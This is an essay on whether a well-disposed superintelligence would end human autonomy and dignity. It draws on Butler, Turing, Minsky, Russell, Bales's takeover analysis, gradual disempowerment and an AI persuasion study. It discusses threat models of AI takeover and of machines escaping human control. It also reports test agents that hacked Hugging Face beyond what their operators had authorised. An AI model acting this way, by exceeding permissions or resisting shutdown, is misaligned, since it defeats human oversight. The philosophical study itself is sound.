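# Would creating a superior intelligence destroy human autonomy and dignity?

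## The claim, its history and its premises

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of machine intelligence far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Most discussion of its dangers concerns machines that go wrong, because their makers gave them badly chosen goals or because bad people got hold of them. Many writers hold an older worry, that if machines came to surpass people in nearly every ability, people would lose their autonomy (roughly, the running of their own lives) and their dignity (roughly, their worth and standing as human beings), even if the machines worked as intended and treated them kindly. Other writers take the open view, which denies that this follows. On this view, a machine might surpass people without ruling them, and a ruler does not always degrade the people he rules, so the outcome depends on facts and choices that nobody has yet settled.

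### Superintelligence, success and humanism

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had described something similar, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Good's passage and then objects to the literature that grew out of it. He argues that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence is a single dimension on which every agent could be ranked, and that neither discusses intelligence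 at any length. The objection weakens the idea of a single scale more than it weakens Bostrom's definition, because a machine that is ahead in every domain is ahead however one weighs the domains. But Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, and the few things that people still did better might turn out to be the ones that bear on power or on worth.

No machine built so far meets the definition in every area, though machines have beaten the best human players at single games for decades. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, and presumably neither man lost his autonomy or dignity as a result. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives both examples and calls the language systems of that time brittle and often parrot-like, a description that is no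 guide to the systems of late 2026. His more lasting point is that machine abilities advance unevenly. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of chess programs, so he argues that there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". He expects machines to be far ahead of humans in many branches of intelligence long before they are general in all of them.

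Successful creation means that the machine works as intended and is well disposed towards human beings, so any loss of autonomy or dignity would result from success. Extinction through hostile or malfunctioning machines therefore falls outside the definition. Müller distinguishes a narrow "control problem", which is how people can stay in control of a system once it is superintelligent, from a wide one, which is how to make sure that the system turns out well by human standards. Successful creation solves the wide problem but leaves the narrow one open. If success included human control, the claim that people would lose their autonomy would be false by definition, and if it included machine rule, that half of the overall claim would be true by definition.

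Humanism has meant many things, from Renaissance scholarship to secular ethics, but here it means the view that human worth rests on reason and self-direction. This view is ambiguous, because worth might rest on having reason or on having more of it than anything else does. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman (2011), in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, take the second reading when they discuss political liberty. Libertarianism, they write, "requires that man alone is rational", so nobody could justify it in a world of machines as intelligent as people or more so. They point to a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", a machine that would know better than people what is good for them, and conclude that individual liberty becomes meaningless in such a future. They do not argue that libertarianism requires humans to be the only rational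 beings, and that claim needs an argument. If I may run my life because I can reason, it is not obvious why I should lose that permission when another reasoner arrives, even a better one.

### From Butler's letter to Russell's question

The worry is about as old as Darwinism. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants, and that people were daily giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves. In the course of ages, he predicted, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in his present wild state. Butler expected machines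 to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, much as people need their livestock. He still called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

Butler's tone is half satirical, but his complaint is clear. He objects to people losing their rank, since nothing in his forecast makes them suffer. He returned to the thought in *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has abolished its machines. One passage warns that people may be superseded by degrees until they rank no higher beside their own creations than "the beasts of the field" rank beside them. Many people, it continues, seem willing to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they would be better off in it. In the reassuring half of the 1863 letter, machines treat people kindly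 because they depend on them. That kindness would last only as long as the dependence, which matters for later versions of the argument because a superintelligence might not need anyone to feed it.

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated the same feeling as an obstacle to clear thought. He gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people like to believe man is superior to the rest of creation, and best of all necessarily superior, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others and base their belief in human superiority on it. That belief is close to humanism in the sense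 just given. Turing thought the objection too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

This is a fair reply to the objection, since a result can be dreadful and still happen. But Turing did not say whether losing the commanding position would be dreadful, or what exactly people would lose with it. A year later, in a Manchester lecture that Russell quotes, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage one should "expect the machines to take control", but he did not say how bad that would be.

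By 1970 the comparison of humans to domestic animals had returned, this time from inside a laboratory. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, on what might follow if a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences put its own efficiency above its ethical instructions. "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back", Minsky is supposed to have told him. People would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The article's forecasts proved too early. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, and the more cautious researchers Darrach consulted said fifteen.

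That article reports two separate fears. The remark about pets concerns a machine that has escaped its instructions. Immediately afterwards, Darrach reports that Minsky's colleagues feared that even without such a failure, a machine more intelligent than man would severely shock man's sense of his own worth. Both fears have since been defended on philosophical grounds, the first, about domination, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the second, about dignity, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

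Another kind of dissent came from Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whom Darrach visited hoping to be cheered up. Quillian told him that if people and machines ever had to choose sides, he would be loyal to intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise". Slides by Russell attribute a related idea to the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, that once humanity has created higher intelligences, its own preservation may seem less important. On the open view, people may keep what they value, whereas Quillian, Fredkin and Moravec could lose it without minding much.

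Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he took the modern form of the question, "what if we succeed?", from a comic novel by David Lodge. In the novel, a young literary theorist confuses a panel of famous critics by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. It struck Russell that the leading figures of AI had no answer to the equivalent question about their own field. He and Peter Norvig called the last section of the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), "What If We Do Succeed?" They pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

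Later editions covered more risks, but mostly the end of the human race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, described the textbook's treatment of risk in a blog post, *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). One risk the textbook lists is that people might lose "their sense of being unique". It gets a paragraph or two, compared with three and a half pages for extinction. That proportion is probably right for ranking harms by size, but it means the book most students of AI learned from had very little on the humanist's worry.

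Russell's 2022 essay comes closer to the claim. Most of it is about machines that pursue fixed objectives which people have specified badly. Near the end, Russell supposes that researchers have overcome all these obstacles and asks whether humanity would then be safe. He answers "not necessarily". People might become lotus eaters, growing steadily feebler as machines take over the management of civilisation, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). The machines might even recognise the danger and offer to step back so that people had to exert themselves. But people might find that tiring and prefer to design machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them. In this version, people hand the work over willingly and later find that they can no longer do it.

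According to a review of *Human Compatible* in The Next Web, Russell asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent. Supremacy means ranking above others, and on most accounts a person can have autonomy without it.

### The argument in four premises

No single writer sets out the whole case in order, but its parts all appear in the history above. Together they form what can be called the loss argument.

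1. Successful creation means machines that exceed human beings in nearly every cognitive task.
2. Such machines would come to hold power over what happens to human beings.
3. People under such power are not autonomous, however well the machines treat them.
4. Human dignity depends either on autonomy or on standing above other beings.

So successful creation would destroy both human autonomy and human dignity.

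The argument can reach the loss of dignity in two ways, and each needs a different reply. If dignity depends on autonomy, people lose it by losing power, and the argument needs premises 2 and 3. If dignity depends on standing above other beings, premise 1 is nearly enough by itself, because machines that exceed people in almost everything already rank higher, whether or not they rule anybody. Proof that superintelligent machines would never govern people would therefore protect autonomy, but dignity would still be open to Butler's complaint about rank. Someone who shows that dignity is safe under any conditions may still have to admit that autonomy is gone.

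Premise 1 defines what would count as success, without implying that anyone will succeed. Supporters of the open view can accept it, but they dispute the rest of the argument.

Premise 2 is a factual prediction about machines, institutions and human choices, so evidence could in principle count for or against it. Russell gives the short case for it: human intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and therefore they face the problem of retaining power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. This conclusion is weaker than premise 2, which says that people will not solve the problem. Russell proposes a solution, in which the machine pursues human objectives but remains uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what people do and say. Under certain assumptions, such a machine provably has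 no incentive to stop people from switching it off, and in general it will defer to human control. If that design works and people use it, people will keep final authority over machines that are more capable than they are.

The case on the other side rests mostly on delegation. Darrach's informants already expected economic planners, generals and diplomats to hand over judgement to machines step by step, for efficiency and speed. When Darrach asked why people could not just unplug a machine that got out of hand, Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy "is like cutting off its food supply". Being able to switch a machine off gives people little power over it if doing so would cause them too much harm. So premise 2 could come true even if every machine obeyed, and whether it does depends partly on what people choose to hand over.

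Premise 3 is largely conceptual, because the clause "however well the machines treat them" makes it a claim about what autonomy is, whatever the facts about treatment. On one view, a person is autonomous as long as she has real options, makes up her own mind and acts on it without coercion or manipulation. A powerful and well-disposed machine might leave all of that in place. On another view, she lacks autonomy as soon as another agent could overrule her at will, even if it never does. An example from Keiper and Schulman helps to separate the two. A friendly robot is minding a couple's children, and one of them asks for a bowl of ice cream. The robot has to weigh the child's diet, mood and health before it can answer, and has to decide how much force to use if the child helps himself. Keiper and Schulman use the example to show how hard it is to program friendliness, but it also shows that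 the child gets to choose only if the robot decides to let him. Few people mind this for a child, and premise 3 is plausible to the extent that adults beside a superintelligence would be in the same position.

Butler's and Minsky's comparisons with domestic animals are less useful here than they seem, because a dog has no plan of life for its owner to respect or override. Treating a dog well means giving it food, exercise and affection, while treating a person well plausibly includes leaving her decisions alone. A truly well-disposed machine would have to know that. People in its care might then resemble pets only in that the machine could override their decisions if it chose to. That resemblance matters on the second account of autonomy, but anyone who accepts the first account can deny premise 3. Whether machines with that much influence would in practice refrain from steering people is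 a separate, factual question.

Premise 4 is both conceptual and evaluative, because a claim about what dignity depends on is also a claim about what makes human beings worth respecting. Someone who holds the open view can reject either half of the premise. The half about standing conflicts with the ordinary view that a slow person has no less dignity than a quick one. If differences of ability among human beings do not affect dignity, a defender of the premise needs to explain why a difference between human beings and a machine should. The half about autonomy is hard to reconcile with the cases of infants and coma patients, who direct nothing and yet seem to have dignity. A defender can answer that such people belong to a kind of being that normally directs itself. That answer may be right, but it makes dignity depend less closely on the autonomy a person has at a given moment, and the loss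 argument requires that dependence to be close.

Premise 4 is a separate matter from the shock that Minsky's colleagues predicted. Many people may well feel worthless beside superior machines, but that is a question of psychology and does not settle whether they would be worth less. Although Keiper and Schulman say much about liberty, they locate what is human somewhere other than in superior reasoning. What people need and want, they write, "begins the constitution of what we are", and these longings come before rationality and finally go beyond it. If human worth lies there, a machine could reason better than everyone alive without reducing it.

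## Whether superior capability brings power over humans

Premise 2 of the loss argument is that superintelligent machines would come to hold power over humans. Clever people often get their way, which may be why many find this premise obvious. But plenty of clever people take orders from someone less able than themselves, so anyone defending the premise has to explain why machines would be different.

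### Capability, power and control

Capability is how well an agent can perform tasks. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is, roughly, the ability to get somebody else to do what she would not otherwise have done. Russell combines the two when he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other agents want or do. Control is narrower than power, because an agent controls a particular process if its decisions determine what that process does, including whether it stops.

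A patient knows far less about surgery than her surgeon does, yet she decides whether he operates. He has almost complete power over her body while she is under anaesthetic, but she gave him that power for one purpose and a few hours. A business owner can likewise dismiss his tax expert at any time. But if nobody else understands the accounts, he will sign whatever she gives him, and he controls the company's tax affairs in name only. A constitutional monarch has even less control in practice. The monarch legally appoints ministers and approves statutes, but the ministers make the decisions. Ministers can hold this power without being cleverer than the monarch, because parliament, officials and the public accept their decisions and would not accept the monarch's.

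So the surgeon is more capable than the patient without controlling them, and ministers can hold power without being more capable than the monarch. This gives the open view some support, but less than it seems. The patient's control depends on other people who are about as capable as the surgeon, such as judges who punish operations without consent and a second surgeon who can tell whether the first is lying. No human could provide that kind of check on a superintelligence. Humanity might also end up in the monarch's position, formally approving decisions it no longer makes.

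### The gorilla analogy

Russell's short case for premise 2 starts from the power that intelligence gives people over other species. In *Human Compatible* he calls the difficulty the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do with forests. Few people who clear forests wish gorillas harm. The analogy is therefore a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only a hostile machine could take control of humanity's future.

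The gorilla analogy fails on the point most important to the loss argument, because gorillas did not design humans or choose their aims. Humans evolved to want land, timber and meat, and those wants conflict with what gorillas need. Engineers at least try to choose a machine's aims, and creation counts as successful here only if they have managed it. Gorillas also could not test early humans before letting them loose, write laws for them or refuse to hand over the forest. No species has ever designed its own successor, so the analogy provides no track record for this case.

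History also suggests that intelligence alone did not make humans dangerous to gorillas. For most of their existence, humans with much the same brains as today's lived on the same continent as gorillas without endangering them. The danger came with farming, guns, trade and large populations. A defender of premise 2 can answer that a superintelligence would quickly acquire the equivalents. Perhaps it would, but only if it wanted them or people gave them to it.

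### Whether powerful machines mean powerless people

Bales examines a step missing from the analogy. He points out that much of the literature on AI takeover argues that AI systems might gain vast power, but neglects the further claim that humans would lose theirs as a result. He grants the first claim for the sake of argument. The usual argument for it is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, so systems that pursue goals will tend to seek them (the instrumental convergence thesis). Such systems might also be more capable than people, more numerous, and already at work in armies and economies.

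Bales shows that machines could gain one kind of power without people losing any. The argument that one party's gain in power is always another's loss confuses power-over, which requires someone who is under it, with power-to, which is the ability to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, for example, while her patients gain years of life in which to do things. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what helps an agent get things done, so it is about power-to and doesn't directly imply anything about power over people.

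To repair the argument, Bales distinguishes three ways of losing power. People are dominated if someone has illegitimate power over them. An honourable basketball coach has power over a team but doesn't dominate it, because the coach directs it with its consent and for its good. People are incapacitated if they can no longer build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful pursuits. Humanity is disenfranchised if humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Someone could still be comfortable and busy in a disenfranchised humanity, which is close to what Butler expected for people under the machines.

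On one repaired argument, machines would seek power over people as a means, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the machines off or building rivals. This requires machines in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where they are capable enough to command people but not so capable that they have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. He leaves open whether the zone exists. If capabilities grow steadily, machines might pass through it and disempower people only for a time, but any machine able to overpower people might already be too capable to need them. A superintelligence is probably above the zone, so on this argument a wider gap in capability can make power over humans less likely.

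The same argument is also strongest if force works better than trade in dealing with people, which Bales doubts. People would retaliate against force, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems competed, people might ally with some against others. Nations often find it cheaper to buy from one another than to conquer one another, and the same might be true for a machine. Trade does not remove the worry altogether, because rich parties can use economic pressure and manipulation to get their way, but anyone who raises this worry has to explain how that would happen.

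Bales's other repaired argument, which doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone, is that an agent that gathers resources or rebuilds the world changes the conditions in which everyone else lives, even if it gives no orders. How bad this would be depends on the scope of the machine's goals. A trading system that has one minute to advice on a single sale needs few resources. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, more resources would always help, and it might take what people need to live. Bales also describes a milder outcome, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while machines build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might flourish on Earth but have no say in most of what happened. He thinks this could happen if the machines cared a little about people, or if people had weapons destructive enough to make attacking them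 not worthwhile.

Bales closes with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern goals: some systems will pursue goals, some of these goals will be broad, people will lack enough control to make the goals compatible with human flourishing, and seeking power will help achieve the goals. Three concern the means of gaining power: goal-driven systems will be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The other three concern the setting: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than peaceful cooperation, and systems gather power in ways that take it from others. The case does not need all ten claims, and disempowerment would not be certain even if all ten were true. Bales considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative and leans towards scepticism about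 takeover.

Much of this list does not apply to successful creation, because Bales assumes throughout that the machines have no concern for human flourishing, and a well-disposed superintelligence has such concern by definition. It would not strip people of what they need, nor would it want to force them to work. The claim that people will voluntarily hand over substantial power still applies, and if premise 2 is true of successful creation, this is the most likely reason. A machine that ran the armies and the economy could presumably overrule people if it chose to, however kindly it felt toward them. Whether that unused ability is already a form of domination is a further dispute. Bales also mentions, but sets aside, the related possibility that AI systems at work in ever more places might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, even if no machine had tried to take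 control.

### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose influence over the main systems of society through the ordinary growth of AI, even without hostile machines or any single great advance in capability. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe, a term that covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

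The argument starts with why institutions serve people. Elections and laws are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Dean Ball explains the political side of this in more detail in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the first post on a blog run by his team at OpenAI, where he writes in his own name. He observes that states have always exercised force through soldiers and police, and have paid for them with taxes on human work. Rulers therefore had to bargain with the many people whose cooperation they depended on.

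Next, machines become able to do the work, and managers and officials adopt them because they are cheaper, faster or better. This can happen even if the machines have no desires. Each decision to adopt them can be sensible on its own, because a firm that refuses loses customers to one that does not, and a government that refuses may fall behind its rivals.

As machines take over work, institutions need people less, and people lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. Strikes, for example, lose their force when nobody relies on the strikers' work. Ball describes a state that draws its revenue from data centres and projects force with autonomous weapons, so it no longer depends on taxpayers' money or soldiers' obedience. People might keep their votes and written rights but have less and less power to defend them. He writes that human beings can be on the way to disempowerment even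 while voting continues.

Obedient machines would not prevent any of this, so the argument applies more directly than a takeover story does to the successful creation of a superior intelligence. But if the machines obey the owners of a few companies or the rulers of a few states, most people lose power and a small number gain it. Premise 2, which is about machines holding power, would then be false, though ordinary people might not notice the difference. For premise 2 to become true in this way, the owners and rulers would also have to give up control.

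*The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay Ball adapted from an October lecture at Harvard, is about that further step. It appears on OpenAI's website with a note that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily the company's. Ball asks the reader to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and manufacture the goods, all better than human competitors, even those who use AI themselves. Human managers and owners would then only slow the company down, and would have a powerful incentive to give up control. If the same happened throughout the world economy, people would give up their control of commerce, and markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

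Ball does not claim to know whether people would benefit enormously from machines that held them in high regard, a few people would gain extraordinary power over the rest, or everyone would become irrelevant together. He thinks there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that human primacy will end in some such way. He says people seldom voice this belief, so it is hard to check how many hold it. He hates the prospect of human primacy ending. According to The Harvard Crimson's report *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people share the intuition that this future is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good.

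Ball's evidence against inevitability is the labour market. He argued that a believer in the consensus, told five or ten years ago about today's AI systems, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is, and much more disempowerment in general. This counts against the view that people lose their place as soon as machines can fill it. It is weaker evidence about the later stages, because employers still need people for most of what they do, and the argument is that people lose influence only as that need disappears. Ball admitted that he might be wrong. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, he said, many of the foundations of liberalism might have to go "out the window".

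*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the scenario itself, observing that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption is open to question because progress in AI needs chip factories, electricity and research budgets, which depend on working institutions. The objection weakens accounts in which AI wears institutions down until they collapse more than it weakens the version by Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions could keep working very well while no longer serving people.

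Being needed may also matter less than the argument implies. Pensioners have considerable influence in most democracies, even though few employers need their labour. Workers, though, have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, and humanity as a whole would not have that protection. Oil states may be a better comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes have often been less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Institutions that people build while they have bargaining power can apparently survive the loss of some of that power, but it is unknown whether they could survive the loss of nearly all of it.

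### Machines that defer

The simplest version of Russell's deferential machine is an "assistance game" between one human, who knows her own preferences, and one robot, which has to satisfy them without knowing what they are. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible preferences, and revises those probabilities as the game goes on.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a robot would leave its off switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets her decide, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide, and its only reason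 for doing so is concern for her preferences. Russell also reports that a robot which knows nothing about human preferences will still tend to take actions that widen the person's options, which is nearly the opposite of what premise 2 implies.

The result depends on her judging well. If she recognises a good or bad plan only half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead without her. With these numbers, waiting is better only if she is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is sure the plan is good gains nothing by waiting. A superintelligence that had studied people for years would have fewer doubts about what they wanted and more about their judgement, so its reasons to defer might weaken as it improved. A designer could tell it to defer regardless, but it would then defer because of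 the instruction rather than for the reasons given in the proof.

Russell lists other difficulties. People's preferences conflict, so the machine needs a way to decide whose count. Preferences also change with experience, and the machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. It would then still be deferring to people, but to wishes it had largely produced. Everyone who builds powerful systems would also have to adopt the design, and Russell is not optimistic that they will, given how badly the world has dealt with malicious software.

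Even a machine that deferred perfectly could leave its owner approving decisions he doesn't understand, like a man who signs the forms his tax expert prepares. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The company proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the system. The company suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. How well a model predicts text is at best an indirect guide to its ability to gain power. The proposal avoids premise 2 without refuting it, since it would stop developers from building the machines that premise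 1 describes until people could keep up with them.

### Rival systems and reserved decisions

Some writers put more trust in a balance among many powers than in the design of any one machine. Ball draws on James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution and wanted to set ambition against ambition so that nobody could dominate the rest. Ball applies this idea to companies, governments and AI systems. But he does not want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual could harm millions would be no better balanced than one dominated by a single power.

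Rival systems can protect people by checking one another only if they are roughly equal in capability, they do not collude, and some of them take the side of human beings. Without the last condition, humans could be left with no say, just as gorillas have had none while human nations have checked one another for centuries. In successful creation the machines are well disposed, so this condition might hold, and Bales suggests that systems which cared about human flourishing could build institutions to restrain those that did not. Collusion is harder to rule out. The Harvard Crimson recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Ball says that agents built on one another's discoveries in ways that their operators had not authorised. The incident is weak evidence about well-behaved rivals, because these agents belonged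 to a single company and had gone wrong, but it does count against assuming that separate systems will act independently.

The remaining safeguard is law that reserves certain decisions to people. One of Ball's principles is that any high-stakes action by an AI system that affects other people's safety or property must be traceable to a responsible human being or a human-controlled organisation. He repeats Madison's warning that "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper, do not restrain power. Such a law can work only if its enforcers do not depend on the machines they police and officials understand enough to refuse a machine's recommendation. It must also bind competitors, since a country that keeps people involved in these decisions may otherwise lose to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues also call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes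 to society.

Strict rules could themselves concentrate power. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, published in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, is a critical reply to the Harvard lecture. It takes Ball's remedies to include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and objects that this might create a monopoly that the government runs at everyone else's expense. Most people would then have no more say than if machines ruled.

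A decision that the law reserves for humans can also become a formality without any change in the law. In Britain, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Similarly, an official whose approval is needed for every recommendation a machine makes may soon stop refusing if the machine is nearly always right and she cannot follow its reasoning.

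## Personal autonomy: what it requires and what a superior agent could take away

Personal autonomy is about running one's own life. An official who signs whatever a machine recommends has lost some of her power over public affairs, but she may still live as she likes. According to premise 3 of the loss argument, people under the power of superior machines would lose their personal autonomy even if the machines treated them well. Whether that is true depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers have given several answers.

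### What autonomy requires

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts, neither of whom can stop. One hates his craving and, when he gives in, feels moved by something other than himself. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade, so he acts on a desire that he wants to act on. Gerald Dworkin turned this idea into a definition of autonomy as, roughly, the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. Many variants followed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, all of these "hierarchical" accounts are responses to Frankfurt, who changed his own view many times.

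On accounts of this kind, a person is autonomous if she endorses what moves her, usually regardless of what she values. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts this with a stricter approach, on which autonomy also requires the capacity to revise one's values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On that approach, a man whose values plainly ruin his life might lack autonomy even though he endorses them all.

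Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that autonomy depends on people's circumstances as well as their minds. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrated the second condition with two imaginary people who lack adequate options. A man has fallen into a pit, where he will spend the rest of his life with enough food and no way to climb out or call for help. His only choices are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. All her strength and wit go into staying alive, and almost everything she decides is a matter of life or death. Raz thought that neither was autonomous,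 though both may reason perfectly well and no other person interferes with them.

Relational accounts, many of them by feminist philosophers, hold that autonomy depends on people's relationships with one another. A mild version says that people need others in order to learn to reflect and choose. Stronger versions make certain relationships part of what autonomy is, so that a wife who needs her husband's permission for everything lacks autonomy even if she is content and he always agrees. Some writers add that a person must see herself as entitled to answer for her own choices. These accounts are not sharply separate from Raz's. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues, based on his treatment of coercion, that his view is itself deeply relational.

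None of these accounts mentions being the most capable agent. The closest feature is reasoning ability, which Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, identify as common to many mainstream accounts. They argue that people who reasoned better would be more autonomous. If so, a superintelligence might be more autonomous than any human being, but its ability would not impair anyone else's reasoning, so being surpassed does not by itself reduce human autonomy.

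A superior agent could give people information, offer advice that is always better than their own judgement, predict their choices, or shape their wishes. These actions lie somewhere between ordinary conversation and brainwashing or addiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* gives as the standard examples of lost autonomy. The entry calls the distinction between influences that undermine autonomy and those that merely play a part in a person's decisions "extremely elusive".

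### Information that persuades

A machine that only informs people seems to support their autonomy on any account of what autonomy requires. A patient who learns the survival rates for two treatments has more to reflect on, and she may discover a third treatment. But giving people facts is also a very effective way to change their minds, and machines now do it better than people do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. They measured each effect against the ratings of people who had only chatted with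 a machine about a nonpolitical topic.

The human opponents were strong. The researchers took roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a tournament and also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm also took part.

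| Human persuaders | Change in attitude, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the 13 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how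 many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

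Someone who changes her mind on learning a relevant fact has used her judgement, so these results do not show that the AI overrode anyone's judgement. But if false claims move people about as much as true ones, their judgement was filtering out little of what was false. A well-disposed machine would not lie, but it could draw on far more facts than anyone can read in a quarter of an hour. By choosing which 37 to mention, it could probably lead many people to either side of a question, though the experiments did not test this.

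The fading suggests that a single conversation takes little autonomy from a person, though an assistant she talks to every day might take more. The participants had also agreed to talk to a stranger and heard only one side. A person who heard two machines argue opposite sides, as skilled advocates do in court, might judge better than she would with no machine at all.

### Advice that is better than one's own judgement

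Suppose you answer 70 per cent of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly, an adviser answers 95 per cent correctly, and your errors are independent of the adviser's. When you disagree, exactly one of you is right. Only the adviser is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 per cent of cases, and only you are right in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5 per cent. You therefore disagree in 32 per cent of cases, and the adviser is right in 28.5 / 32, or about 89 per cent, of those.

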